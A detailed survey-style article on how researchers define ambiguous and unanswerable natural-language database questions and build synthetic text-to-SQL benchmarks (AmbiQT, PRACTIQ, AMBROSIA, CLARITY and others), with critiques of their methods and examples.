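# Synthetic benchmarks for ambiguous and unanswerable natural-language database queries

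## When is a database question ambiguous, and when is it unanswerable?

A synthetic benchmark for ambiguous and unanswerable database queries is a set of test questions that researchers generate so that each has several right answers or none. It tests text-to-SQL systems, which take a question in ordinary language and a description of a database, then write a query in SQL, the standard database language. Researchers also call this task NL2SQL or semantic parsing. Most other test sets for these systems assume exactly one right query per question.

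A relational database keeps its facts in tables. Each row describes one thing, each column holds one kind of fact about it, and the schema is the list of tables, columns and links between tables. Take a table called `stadium`, modelled on an example that Dong, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PRACTIQ*, use:

| name | standing | seating |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| South | 5,000 | 45,000 |

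"Which stadiums seat more than 40,000 people?" has one sensible translation, `SELECT name FROM stadium WHERE seating > 40000`, and the answer is South. "What is the maximum capacity?" is ambiguous. `SELECT MAX(standing) FROM stadium` gives 12,000, and `SELECT MAX(seating) FROM stadium` gives 45,000. Someone who wants to know how many people fit into the bigger stadium would add the columns. `SELECT MAX(standing + seating) FROM stadium` gives 50,000. Dong and colleagues list only the first two readings, so even a careful benchmark builder can miss one. All three queries run without an error, and a user who receives 45,000 has no hint that the system chose between readings. A question about ticket prices is unanswerable because the table holds no prices.

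### Counting the right queries

*NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* (Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, 2024) proposed the usual definition. It maps each question to the set of non-equivalent SQL queries on the database that acceptably answer it, or to a special symbol if the database cannot answer it. A question is ambiguous if its set contains at least two queries.

Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, added a third input, the knowledge that someone supplies alongside the database, and put the empty set in place of the special symbol. For a question q, a database D and supplied knowledge K, with S the set of non-equivalent valid queries on D:

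f(q, D, K) = { s ∈ S : s correctly answers q on D given K }

Each member of the set f(q, D, K) is one reading of the question. The question is unanswerable if the set is empty, answerable if the set has exactly one member, and ambiguous if the set has two or more.

Whether a question counts as ambiguous depends on what "non-equivalent" means. `MAX(standing + seating)` and `MAX(seating + standing)` are different strings but the same query. Floratou and colleagues count two queries as equivalent only if they return the same results on every possible state of the database. Suppose a user asks which stadium has the largest capacity, which could mean seating, standing room or the total. South has the most seating and the largest total, while North has the most standing room. The seating and total readings give the same answer on today's data, but they would give different answers if North opened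 10,000 more standing places. The question therefore has three readings under the strict test and two under a test that compares only current results.

Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, use the looser test, under which queries differ if their execution results differ. They do not count doubt about the output format, such as which extra columns a user would like to see, as ambiguity. Without some tolerance for format, a large share of ordinary questions would be ambiguous. For example, Papicchio, Papotti and Cagliero (2024), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Questions in Semantic Parsing*, introduce text-to-SQL with a table Emp(name, age, salary) and a request for all the employees with a salary above 2k. Their query returns only the names. A query that returned whole rows would satisfy most people just as well, but its results would differ, so even this clear request would count as ambiguous.

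The weakest word in the definition is "correctly", because the formula doesn't specify which queries qualify. Floratou and colleagues asked two people to apply their definition to the 272 questions of KaggleDBQA, an existing text-to-SQL dataset. The two agreed on about 62% of the questions, and at least one of them marked 112 as ambiguous. Those figures imply roughly 103 disagreements, so both people called only about nine questions ambiguous. Floratou and colleagues concluded that a better definition would account for how likely each reading is. The current definition gives a far-fetched reading as much weight as an obvious one.

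### The same words with a different label

Since f takes three inputs, the label belongs to all three together. The question "What is the maximum capacity?" can get any of the labels without a change to a single word of it:

| Columns of the table | Supplied knowledge | Right queries | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| name, standing, seating | none | 3 | ambiguous |
| name, standing, seating | "capacity means seats" | 1 | answerable |
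| name, standing, seating | "capacity means seats" and "capacity means seats plus standing room" | 2 | ambiguous |
| name, capacity | none | 1 | answerable |
| name | none | 0 | unanswerable |

BIRD, a widely used human-made dataset from 2023, gives systems knowledge like that in the second column. It provides short notes, called "evidence", that help to interpret a question, and descriptions of the database columns. This material can be misleading. Sullutrone and colleagues found that the descriptions for BIRD's financial database give the date format as YYMMDD, although the dates are stored as YYYY-MM-DD, and give loan amounts in US dollars, although the bank is Czech.

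Whether a question is ambiguous can even depend on the rows in the database. "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a list for each gym, or only the activities that all the gyms have in common. Saparina and Lapata point out that their database supports both readings because several gyms offer the same class, yoga. If no class were common to all the gyms, the query for the second reading would return an empty table, and few people would think of that reading. Saparina and Lapata therefore build their databases around the ambiguity they want, and for questions of this kind they keep a pair of queries only if the two return different, non-empty results.

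### Where several readings come from

*Probing Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that comes from the design of the schema from ambiguity that comes from language. The stadium question is of the first kind, because one word in it fits two columns and clearer names in the schema would remove the ambiguity. Sullutrone and colleagues give an example university schema in which students have both a personal and an institutional email address, so a request for "the students' emails" is ambiguous in the same way. Values within a column can also overlap. Dong and colleagues ask who the chemistry teacher is in a school whose subject column contains "Organic Chemistry" and "Physical Chemistry". Whole tables can overlap too. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023), which introduced the AmbiQT dataset, notes that this is common in databases that combine several data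 sources.

The wording of a question can make it ambiguous even when the schema is tidy. The gym question is a case of quantifier scope, because "each" can take the gyms one at a time (the distributive reading) or all together (the collective reading). The other classic structure is attachment. In "professors and students in engineering", the last two words can restrict only the students or both groups. A similar request in Saparina and Lapata's data asks for screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract. The database matters here too, since the wider reading requires it to record a contract type for screenwriters as well as editors.

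Vague words leave a threshold open. "List recent courses" has no single translation because "recent" could mean this term or the last five years, and each cut-off gives a different query. Floratou and colleagues found a question in KaggleDBQA where the measure itself is unclear. It asks which pesticide is "easiest" to test, which could refer to the concentration or to the number of samples the test needs.

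Sullutrone and colleagues added two further causes, which they say no earlier taxonomy covered explicitly. The first is a missing fact about the user. "What are my courses?" has one valid query for each person who might be asking, because the database can list anybody's courses. The second is conflicting knowledge, where the supplied notes contain two incompatible definitions of the same concept, such as student performance. The third row of the table above shows the same kind of conflict for stadiums.

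### Why no query may exist

The simplest reason a question is unanswerable is a missing table or column. The university schema has students, teachers and courses but no administrative staff, so nobody can use it to list the engineering department's administrative staff. Sometimes the database contains all the facts but no link between them. Dong and colleagues describe a database with students in one group of tables and library books in another, and no shared column to connect them, so nobody can tell from it which student borrowed a given book.

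A missing column is dangerous when a model can mistake a similar column for it. Floratou and colleagues imagine a table of singers with a cause of death and a column called `year`, which holds the year of the singer's first album. Asked how many singers died of covid in 2021, a model is likely to filter on `year = 2021`. The query runs but returns a wrong result. Only someone who knows what `year` means in this table can tell that the question is unanswerable.

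Other questions need outside information. A request for "grades in alphabetic notation" requires a rule for converting numbers to letters, which may be in neither the database nor the notes. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, represented off-topic requests by pairing database schemas with small talk. They also recognised questions that ordinary SQL cannot express, a type that later work often omits. For example, "Who is the first away team on the chart?" asks about a row's position in a table that does not record row order.

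### Where the taxonomies disagree

Benchmarks differ on which questions are ambiguous and which are unanswerable, most clearly when a question contains an undefined term. Dong and colleagues classify a question about "underage" patients as ambiguous because the cut-off age can vary and needs a definition. Sullutrone and colleagues would treat a subjective word like "recent" the same way, but they call a question unanswerable if it depends on an objective fact or policy that nobody has supplied, which could well include a legal age limit. The label affects how a system is scored. Dong and colleagues want the system to ask for the age and then write a query. For questions labelled unanswerable, Sullutrone and colleagues count any query as a failure and expect the system to explain what is missing.

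The formula does not settle this. Sullutrone and colleagues argue that "my courses" is ambiguous because each possible user gives one valid query. By the same reasoning, the question about alphabetic grades ought to be ambiguous too, because each possible grading rule gives one valid query. The cases seem to differ in whether the user can supply the missing fact. Users know who they are, so it makes sense to ask them, but they may well not know the university's grading policy. This is a reasonable basis for a taxonomy, but it requires judging what users know rather than counting valid queries.

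Missing values raise a different difficulty. Dong and colleagues ask for the home ground of the New York Yankees in a table of teams that does not include them, and label the question unanswerable. But a valid query exists, and it returns an empty result. Whether that result is a correct answer ("there is no such team here") or a failure depends on what the table is meant to cover. The corresponding category in ABISS lists only missing tables, columns and relationships.

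*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the newest taxonomies, with nine kinds of flawed question in four groups. It separates ambiguity from "unclear intent" and from a "missing constraint", such as an omitted filter. It also includes questions whose conditions contradict each other, such as a request for stadiums with more than 40,000 seats and fewer than 30,000. By the formula, that request has a correct query, which always returns nothing. For all nine kinds, Lin and colleagues want a system to recognise the flaw and hold back the SQL, so for the stadium question they expect no query until someone has resolved the doubt. Dong and colleagues also accept a query that returns both capacities at once.

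Some of the disagreement is only about names. Zhang and colleagues list "ambiguous" as one of four types of *unanswerable* question, and *Query Carefully* (2025) also counts column and value ambiguities as unanswerable. Saparina and Lapata use "vagueness" to cover cases such as a question about a bank that could refer to the bank, one of its branches, or both. Sullutrone and colleagues would more likely call that a problem of mapping words to the schema, and they reserve "vagueness" for words like "recent". A model's scores on "unanswerable" or "vague" questions therefore cannot be compared across benchmarks without checking what each benchmark includes under those labels.

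The distinction is even less clear in actual use. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) examined 42 exchanges in which a system asked healthcare professionals for clarification. One professional had asked which country's microbial frequencies most resembled those of an intensive care unit. The database had no data by country, so the question was unanswerable under the formula. The system still asked what sort of comparison or which outside source the person had in mind, which was probably the most useful response.

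A question can also have more than one problem. In "What is the maximum capacity of the newer stadiums?", "capacity" is ambiguous and "newer" requires an opening date that the table lacks. The formula labels the question only as unanswerable, so the ambiguity goes unrecorded. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for typically assuming a single source of ambiguity per question. Sullutrone and colleagues concede the same limit in their own data, where each question has one primary category.

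### Why researchers began to generate questions

The standard datasets were of little help. Many synthetic benchmarks start from BIRD or from Spider (2018), a human-made collection of about 5,700 queries on 200 databases, with matching questions. Both pair each question with a single gold query, the one that the benchmark counts as correct. *ARCS* (2026) observes that the assumption of one correct query rarely holds in practice, particularly for users who lack knowledge of the domain. Spider's questions are also unusually clear. According to the AmbiQT paper, its column names usually appear verbatim in the question, so that "born state" refers to a column called `born_state`. People who have never seen the schema do not phrase questions that way. When an ordinary dataset does contain ambiguous questions, as Floratou and colleagues found in KaggleDBQA, a system that picks a sensible reading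 other than the gold query's wrongly gets no credit.

Researchers can also collect problem questions from people. *CoSQL* (Yu and colleagues, 2019) recorded 3,007 dialogues about 200 databases. In each dialogue, a crowd worker played the user, and one of 25 computer science students who knew SQL played the system. The student labelled each user turn, with separate labels for questions that were ambiguous, unrelated to the database or impossible to answer.

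Papers differ on how many such questions the dialogues contain. Er and colleagues write of "a significant amount" and say that about 40% of user questions do not convert directly into SQL, a share that includes every "thank you" and "goodbye". Zhang and colleagues later drew 962 ambiguous questions from the data, about 6% of the 15,598 user turns. Dong and colleagues found only about 190 unanswerable questions, 34 of which led to a clarification in the next turn. The set-up may have kept the numbers low, because each worker read through the tables and then received a Spider question as a goal, and so knew what the database held before asking anything.

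TriageSQL, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2020, shows the shortage more starkly. They believed theirs was the first work to focus on unanswerable questions in text-to-SQL, and they had to assemble the dataset from 21 existing ones, several of them unrelated to SQL. It has about 390,000 questions, but its training set contains only 956 ambiguous questions, compared with 139,884 answerable ones. To reach 500 ambiguous questions for the test set, the team wrote rules that altered clear questions, such as shortening "away team" to "team" when the table also had a home team, and then labelled about 200 of the results by hand. After training on a sample of this data, RoBERTa, a language model of that period, identified only 9% of the ambiguous test questions.

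The later benchmarks use the same idea as those hand-checked alterations. A builder who starts from a clear question with a known query and makes one deliberate change knows what is wrong with each resulting question, and can produce as many as the budget allows. Dong and colleagues created the stadium question this way, by having a language model split the single capacity column in the original Spider table into two.

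## How is a clear question made ambiguous by changing the database?

Several benchmarks split a database column and leave the wording of the question unchanged, as Dong and colleagues did with stadium capacity. A program can then derive a query for each new reading of the question from the original query.

### One column out, two columns in

*Know What I don't Know* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced NoisySP, an early dataset of this kind. The team first sorted about 3,000 questions that a commercial text-to-SQL product had failed to handle. About 20% were ambiguous or unanswerable, and in 45% of those a word in the question fitted more than one column, so the team concentrated on columns. It took its questions from WikiSQL and WTQ, two older datasets in which each question concerns a single table.

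The procedure starts from a question, the table's columns and the query, and changes only the columns. A program deletes a column that the query uses. CTA, an existing tool for proposing table columns, then suggests replacements. These should fit the rest of the table and be closely related to the deleted column without meaning the same thing. The program ranks the candidates by length and by similarity to the deleted column, and adds the top two to the table. In the paper's example, a table of sports results has the columns Date, Attendance, Record and Score, and the question is "What is the score where record is 0–2?" The program replaces Score with Our Score and Opponent Score.

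Each finished example consists of Q, the new columns C′ and the old query S, which refers to a column that no longer exists. The outdated query is not a problem because the main task in NoisySP is to find the ambiguous word ("score") and the columns it could refer to, which doesn't require a gold query for each reading. The dataset has 8,673 ambiguous questions, and human annotators checked the new columns in the development and test portions.

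How ambiguous the question becomes depends on the pair of columns. One NoisySP question asks for the minimum population of a parish with a certain area, and the altered table has columns for total estimated population and foreign-born population. Most people who ask for a population want the total, so few would find this question ambiguous. Another question asks for a "name" where the table has a birth name and a first name, and the intended column is much less clear.

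Adding columns can also leave a question clear. *EvoSchema* (2026) tests whether text-to-SQL systems cope when a database's design changes. It too adds columns without changing the question, using GPT-3.5 to invent them. Wang and colleagues look for columns that overlap in meaning, but the *EvoSchema* prompt tells GPT-3.5 to avoid names similar in meaning to the existing ones. A filter then removes repeated names, and each question keeps a single gold query.

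### Four changes to Spider

In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues applied the method to databases with several tables and gave each ambiguous question two gold queries. They built their dataset, AmbiQT, by changing Spider's databases in four ways. The table below shows each change on a stadium table with the columns `id`, `name` and `capacity`. The stadium queries are made-up examples, but the counts are from AmbiQT.

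| Change | Questions in AmbiQT | First gold query | Second gold query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a column with two | 1,240 | `SELECT MAX(standing) FROM stadium` | `SELECT MAX(seating) FROM stadium` |
| Replace a table with two | 1,417 | `SELECT MAX(capacity) FROM arena` | `SELECT MAX(capacity) FROM venue` |
| Repeat a column in a second table | 288 | `SELECT name, capacity FROM stadium` | `SELECT s.name, c.capacity FROM stadium AS s JOIN stadium_capacity AS c ON s.id = c.id` |
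| Add a table of precomputed results | 101 | `SELECT MAX(capacity) FROM stadium` | `SELECT max_capacity FROM stadium_summary` |

No language model writes any of this SQL. For the column change, ChatGPT receives the names of the database, the table and its columns, and returns two alternative names for each column. A program then takes the original query y and swaps the old column name c for each of the new names:

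y₁ = y[c → c₁]

y₂ = y[c → c₂]

The program changes one column at a time and makes at most three examples from each Spider question. The table change works the same way, but with table names. Together these two changes account for 87% of AmbiQT's 3,046 questions.

Both cases require removing the old name. If `capacity` stayed in the table beside `seating`, a question about "capacity" would clearly refer to that column. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted the two readings to be about equally relevant to the question.

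The third change applies when a query selects at least two columns from the same table. The program creates a second table that contains only the primary key (the column that identifies each row) and one of the selected columns. That column also stays in the original table, so the original query still works and becomes the first gold query. The second gold query fetches the column from the new table through a join, which matches rows from two tables. This change is modeled on large databases, which often store one logical table in several pieces.

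The last change applies to queries that calculate something, such as an average for each type of pet. The program adds a table containing the average, sum, minimum and maximum for each group. The original query calculates the answer, and the second gold query looks it up in the new table. Bhaskar and colleagues had in mind data warehouses such as Data Commons, where a state's "total rice production" may already be stored.

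The team reported spending less than $100 in total on ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, including the cost of running the experiments. Reports of AmbiQT's size vary. Saparina and Lapata count 23,295 ambiguous questions, probably because they also included training material.

### Two meanings, or two routes to one answer?

Some of these changes allow two different queries for a question that still has only one meaning. In their join change, Bhaskar and colleagues copy a single column into a second table. As long as the two copies agree, both queries return the same capacity for the same stadium. Their motivating example is different because it has a database that keeps people's email addresses in one table and their postal addresses in another. A request for somebody's "address" could mean either, and the answers would differ. Adding a table of precomputed results also leaves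 the question with one meaning, since a correctly stored maximum is equal to the calculated one.

Whether such a question counts as ambiguous depends on the test for equivalent queries. Under the strict test of Floratou and colleagues, the two queries differ, because somebody could update one copy and forget the other. Under Saparina and Lapata's looser test, they count as one reading as long as the copies agree. The choice of query can matter in a real company, where summary tables go out of date. But the user then needs to know which figure is current, and asking what they meant would not help.

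Saparina and Lapata raise a related objection to the table change, which they describe as copying and renaming existing tables. They say this duplicates information and makes the databases unrealistic. Their example is a "Scriptwriters" table added to a database that already has a "Screenwriters" table with the same content. A competent designer would not do that on purpose. Bhaskar and colleagues could reply that overlapping tables are common where a database combines several sources, and they are, but two sources would rarely contain exactly the same rows. The question "How many singers do we have?" has two different answers if one source lists 900 singers and the other 1,100, but only one answer if one table is a copy of the other.

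The column change is also weaker when the new names are close synonyms. AmbiQT uses `nationality` and `citizenship` for a singer's country, and `file_name` and `record_name` for the name of a document. These names give a model two valid choices, but a user who wants a document's record name would probably be happy with its file name. Standing and seating capacity are a better pair because people have reasons to want one and not the other.

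### Working backwards to a conversation

PRACTIQ contains whole conversations in which an assistant asks what the user meant and then answers. Dong and colleagues produce them in three stages, using Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to write the text.

The first stage changes the database. A program parses the original query to find the columns and values it uses. For "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?", the model receives the schema with three sample values per column, the question, the query and the column to replace. It identifies the word in the question that refers to the column, proposes five alternative names and keeps two. Both should be obvious and about equally likely interpretations of the question, and similar in style to the table's other columns. If no pair is good enough, the model returns an empty list. The prompt specifies phrases with the same meaning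 as the original column, although the paper describes the goal as names that are similar but not equivalent. Standing capacity and seating capacity, for example, fit the paper's description but not the prompt's.

In the second stage, the program fills in a template in which the assistant asks which of the two columns the user wants. It then writes the final query by replacing `capacity` with, say, `seating` in the original SQL. The language model then writes the user's reply to the assistant, explaining that they meant seats. This way, the model doesn't have to write the SQL, where it might make mistakes. The program runs each final query on the altered database and discards any example whose query fails.

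The third stage makes the dialogue sound more natural and adds a short explanation of the query's result. Automatic checks then remove examples that do not fit their category. For some questions, Dong and colleagues also produce a shorter conversation in which the assistant returns both columns without asking for clarification.

The same method creates two other kinds of ambiguity. The model makes a value ambiguous, such as "chemistry" in the question about the teacher, by replacing it with two more specific values. It makes a filter ambiguous by replacing a column in the WHERE clause, which decides which rows a query includes. PRACTIQ has 171 questions with ambiguous output columns, 122 with ambiguous values and 105 with ambiguous filter columns. Another 303 have vague filter conditions, which the team created by changing the question rather than the database.

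Changing the database doesn't always make a question ambiguous in the way intended. One published example asks for battles in which no ships were lost in the "English Channel". The altered table has columns for each ship's port of origin and destination, and "English Channel" appears in both. The assistant asks which column the user means, and the user chooses the port of origin. But neither column records where a ship was lost, so the question looks unanswerable on this database. The final query instead finds battles that involved no lost ships from the English Channel.

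### Databases built around an ambiguity

Renaming columns cannot produce every kind of ambiguity, and most of Spider's databases do not support questions like the one about the gyms' activities. Saparina and Lapata therefore generated new databases for AMBROSIA and had people write the questions.

The process begins with a domain, such as banking or healthcare, and a sentence pattern for the required structure. For scope ambiguity, the pattern is that each entity has many components and one component is common to many entities. OpenChat, a small open language model, is given ten examples, such as "hospitals have many amenities, and a waiting room is common to many of them", and generates more for the chosen domain. It then writes SQL to create the tables. For gyms, classes and yoga, these are a table of gyms, a table of classes and a third table that records which gym offers which class.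 The link is many-to-many because a gym can offer several classes and several gyms can offer the same class.

The rows matter as much as the tables, because the collective reading returns nothing unless every gym offers the same class. The prompt for filling the database therefore requires every gym to offer the shared class and one other. If the model leaves out any links to the shared class, a program can add them later.

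The constraint for attachment ambiguity is slightly more complex. For a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the database needs at least four people: a screenwriter and an editor with that contract, and one of each with another contract. The screenwriter on the other contract belongs in the answer only if the condition applies to editors alone, rather than to both professions. Without such a row, the queries for the two readings would return the same people.

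OpenChat generated 1,883 sets of concepts. Saparina and Lapata inspected them by hand and kept 881, or 47%. The rest were unusable. For example, "CGI" and "Practical Effects" are reasonable answers to a question about a film's special effects but would be odd names for tables or columns. The team then discarded databases that failed to run, departed from the required structure or looked unnatural, which left 846. People wrote 1,277 ambiguous questions for these databases: 501 with scope ambiguity, 362 with attachment ambiguity and 414 with what the paper calls vagueness.

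For scope and attachment ambiguities, a program first generated both gold queries from templates and ran them to check their results. It also produced a clumsy draft question, such as "What Name of Classes do we have for every Gyms?" Crowd workers rewrote the drafts in natural English and wrote a separate, clear question for each reading.

To create ambiguous questions, the team took a database with separate tables for banks and branches and temporarily merged them into one table of banking institutions. People with SQL experience wrote an ordinary question and query for this simpler database. When the team restored the original tables, the question became ambiguous, because "Who issued CD Special?" could now refer to the bank, the branch or both. Wang and colleagues similarly replace one column with two, but this team started with two real tables, so the final database did not have to contain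 invented synonyms. The writers also had no reason to phrase their questions around the distinction between banks and branches, because they could not see it.

### Control and its price

Researchers change the database mainly because it gives them more control than changing the question. Wang and colleagues argue that automatic changes to free text often go wrong, whereas a table has a fixed structure of rows and columns, so a program can alter exactly one part of it. Bhaskar and colleagues give the same reason. Dong and colleagues add that users often do not know the details of a database, so problems naturally arise when their words do not match its columns.

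These arguments are convincing about the record of the change. But controlling the change doesn't guarantee that the altered database resembles one anybody would use, or that the change has produced two different meanings. For example, a program can correctly replace one column with `nationality` and `citizenship`, which may be too close in meaning to make a question ambiguous.

AMBROSIA avoids the duplicated tables but has other limitations. Its tables have only three to five rows on average. Its databases follow seven basic layouts, four for attachment, two for vagueness and one for scope, and the gold queries for scope and attachment come from fixed templates. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that their table and column names are simple and clear, while those in real databases may be incomplete or full of abbreviations. The benchmark also took more work to build, and its annotators cost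 about £1,600.

The small tables matter particularly for scope ambiguity. With five gyms, all of them could plausibly offer yoga, and a model can check this by reading the rows. In a national database with thousands of gyms, it is much less likely that every gym offers the same class, and a system would have to run a query to find out. AMBROSIA's databases therefore probably make the collective reading look more natural than it would in a large real database.

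*ARCS*, from October 2026, criticises NoisySP, AmbiQT and AMBROSIA for relying on modified or synthetic databases and a small set of predefined templates, and for having only two or three interpretations per question. The criticism of templates is slightly unfair to AMBROSIA's vague questions, for which people wrote the SQL from scratch, but it is generally fair. Researchers still use these datasets. *Probing Ambiguity*, also from October 2026, evaluates its method on 131 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA and on AmbiQT's validation data.

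### The reading that nobody listed

A more basic limitation of swapping column names is that it cannot produce a reading that combines two columns. Replacing one name with another cannot turn `MAX(capacity)` into `MAX(standing + seating)`, so the program always misses the total, however good the two names are. This is why the total is missing from the listed readings of the stadium question.

A single column called "capacity" would normally give the number of people who fit into the stadium, so the total is arguably the closest of the three readings to what the question meant before the change. An answer of 50,000 is therefore reasonable, but neither of the listed queries returns it.

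Returning both columns doesn't fully solve the problem. For this question, `SELECT MAX(standing), MAX(seating) FROM stadium` gives 12,000, which is North's standing capacity, and 45,000, which is South's seating capacity. A user who wants the total and adds them gets 57,000, which is more than either stadium holds.

Other examples also assume that the user wants only one of the options. The "score" of a match usually means both sides' points, so a user who asks for it may want both the Our Score and Opponent Score columns. In PRACTIQ, one question asks how many templates have the type code "useful CV", in a table whose codes include "useful CV 1", "useful CV 2" and "useful professional CV". The assistant asks which one to count, and the user picks "useful CV 2", though many people would have wanted all of them.

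The safest pairs of replacement columns differ in meaning and make no sense when combined. Synonyms produce readings that hardly differ, while parts of a whole produce different readings but add the whole as a third. PRACTIQ gives a good example of a safe pair in a table of museum visitors, where it replaces the age column with "age at entry" and "current age". A user could want either age, or perhaps to see both, but nobody would want their sum.

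Saparina and Lapata deal with part of the problem by allowing a third gold query for vague questions. Their 414 vague questions have 1,239 readings in total, with three readings for 411 of the questions and two for the rest. One question asks for articles with the names of their editors and authors, in a database that has both managing editors and copy editors. The gold queries return the managing editor, the copy editor, or both. This works well for names, which can only be listed together, but with numbers, "both" could mean two separate figures or their sum. An example in Saparina and Lapata's prompt concerns the capacity of a venue, and it gives the possible answers as seating capacity and total capacity. Dong and colleagues' model split the same word into standing and seating capacity, so each pair omits one of the three readings.

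A list of possible queries can also be incomplete because the original question was less clear than it seemed. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) describes a detector for doubtful questions and applies it to Spider. The detector prompts several language models for up to three SQL queries per question, to capture doubt about which column or value the question refers to, or about whether the answer may contain duplicates. Suppose a Spider question asks for the names of documents, and it is unclear whether a name that occurs twice should appear twice. Splitting the name column into `file_name` and `record_name` then gives four possible queries, but AmbiQT's method lists only two.

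A handwritten list of interpretations can also omit reasonable readings and include doubtful ones. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives five queries for "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales." The paper identifies three sources of doubt. "After 2020" may or may not include 2020. "Sales" may refer to a department, a job title or a broader set of roles. The user may want every column or only names and identification numbers. Those options alone allow 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, so the five queries leave out several reasonable ones. One of the five is doubtful because it finds people who joined during 2020 and includes the marketing department. The paper attaches a probability to each query, so a far-fetched reading can at least count for less.

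The effect of an incomplete list of readings depends on the task. If a model only has to say whether a question is ambiguous, two good readings justify the label, even if a third is missing. But a single overlooked reading of a control question makes its "answerable" label wrong. PRACTIQ takes its 1,034 answerable questions directly from Spider, along with any ambiguity they already had. If a model has to produce the readings themselves and the list is missing one, the model can lose credit for a query that a real user would have accepted.

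## How is ambiguity put into the question while the database stays the same?

A builder can also make the stadium question ambiguous by changing the question instead of the database. Suppose the table already has separate columns for standing and seating capacity, and the original question asks for the largest seating capacity. Shortening "seating capacity" to "capacity" makes the question ambiguous. Both columns exist because a designer needed them, so there is no risk of storing the same data twice under different names, as in the screenwriters example. The hard part is finding a word that fits both columns, works in the sentence and sounds like something a user would say.

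Sarwar and colleagues at Oracle automated this approach in CLARITY. *SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) starts from a table alone, without an original question.

### How CLARITY makes a question vague

CLARITY takes a clear question, its valid SQL query and the database schema. GPT-5 does the writing, and GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.3 and Grok-3 Mini Fast do the checking. To make an ambiguous question, the system goes through these steps:

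1. A program parses the query, lists the columns it uses and the values it filters on, and picks one or two of them at random as targets.
2. A search finds columns similar to each target column or, if the target is a value, similar values in the same column. If there are none, the attempt ends.
3. GPT-5 writes a pivot term, the word or phrase that will carry the ambiguity. It must fit several of the similar columns or values and must not already appear in the schema.
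4. The checking models decide whether the term meets those conditions. All of them must approve. A model that objects gives a short reason, and GPT-5 tries again.
5. GPT-5 writes a question around the pivot term. It should keep the intent, structure and style of the original and leave out any clue that would settle the meaning.
6. The checking models confirm that each pivot term appears exactly once, that the question is ambiguous on this schema, and that putting the target back gives a question consistent with the original query. Again, all of them must approve.
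7. A final screening runs the item through predefined tests, and a majority vote decides whether to keep it.

Sarwar and colleagues cap the checking at five rounds, so that a hopeless case cannot loop forever.

The ban on terms from the schema has the same purpose as removing the old column name in AmbiQT. For a table with the columns Cost, Annual Cost and Order Cost, the prompt for step 3 therefore suggests "cost info" rather than "cost".

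CLARITY distinguishes two kinds of column ambiguity by how the search in step 2 works. In lexical ambiguity, the columns share words, so "date" could mean `Production_Date` or `Sale_Date`. In semantic ambiguity, they share a meaning but no words, so "performance" could mean sales achieved or projects completed.

Step 5 prompts GPT-5 to write a new, clear question from the SQL, naming every column in the query and using the original question as a guide to style. GPT-5 then replaces the column names with pivot terms. Because the new question is written from the SQL, it tends to follow the query clause by clause.

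### Two pivot terms in one question

The main novelty of CLARITY is the multi-facet question, which has two or more separate problems. In practice the team stopped at two. If pivot term j fits a group of columns Gⱼ, and the choices are independent, a question with K pivot terms has

|G₁| × |G₂| × … × |G_K|

readings. Two terms that each fit three columns already give nine.

One published example uses a table of insurance claims. The original query lists when people made the claims that were settled for no more than the average amount. Its target columns are `Date_Claim_Made` and `Amount_Settled`, but the table also has `date_claim_settled` and `amount_claimed`. The new question uses the pivot terms "date claim" and "amount" instead, asking for the "date claim" of claims whose amount is at most the average amount. Each term could refer to either of two columns, so the question has four readings,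 and a user could reasonably want any of them.

The example also shows how hard it is to follow the rules. The word "amount" appears twice in the question, although step 6 should allow each pivot term only once. If each "amount" can refer to either column, the question has eight readings instead of four, including some that compare the sum claimed with the average settlement. The phrase "date claim" is also odd. It keeps the words shared by the two column names in their original order, but an English speaker would say "claim date".

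Another published question asks for the total lesson time where the "appellation" is Janessa and the "identity component" is Sawayn. Both terms could refer to a first, middle or last name. The paper labels this as lexical ambiguity, but neither term shares a word with those columns, and the prompt for lexical terms forbids synonyms. CLARITY removes clues from the wording, but the values in the question can still reveal the meaning. A system that can search the data could probably work out the answer, because "Janessa" is likely to occur only among the first names.

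Ambiguous values cause a similar problem, because a term broad enough to cover every option can mean the whole group. One question asks how many addresses there are in the state "U.S. states". The assistant offers a choice of 13 states, including Vermont and New Hampshire, but the obvious reading is a count of the addresses in all of them.

### What counts as a good pivot term

Some of these problems start in the prompts. One example in the instructions for lexical terms has the target `Manager_First_Name` and a group of similar columns for the manager's contact details, email and designation. The recommended term is "Name", which fits none of the columns in the group, and the explanation beside it is about the word "Manager" instead. In the prompt for writing questions, the "clear" and "ambiguous" versions in one pair are the same sentence. Such examples may cause some of the bad terms that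 the checking models later have to catch.

The instructions to the checking models are loose in a different way, because they accept "student" as an ambiguous term for columns with a student's ID, first name and last name. The ambiguity there is mostly about how to identify each student in the answer, which Saparina and Lapata would treat as a question of output format. "Date" in the claims table is a much better example, because the other date would mislead a user who wanted the settlement date.

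### When the context gives the meaning away

Sarwar and colleagues illustrate the context check with a question it rejected. The question asks for "the average number of horses" on "farms with total horses greater than 5000". The pivot term, "horses", could refer to `Working_Horses` or `Total_Horses`. The checking model's explanation was that "average" pointed to working horses and "total" to total horses, leaving no ambiguity.

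The argument is convincing about the filter, because "total horses" is the name of a column, but weaker about the average, because nothing in the word "average" suggests working horses. Someone interested in large farms might well want the average of all their horses, although one could argue that a speaker who says "total horses" in one place must mean something else by plain "horses" in another. The question is clumsy and arguably still ambiguous. The paper lists it under both "implicit disambiguation" and "weak ambiguity signal", with the same explanation each time.

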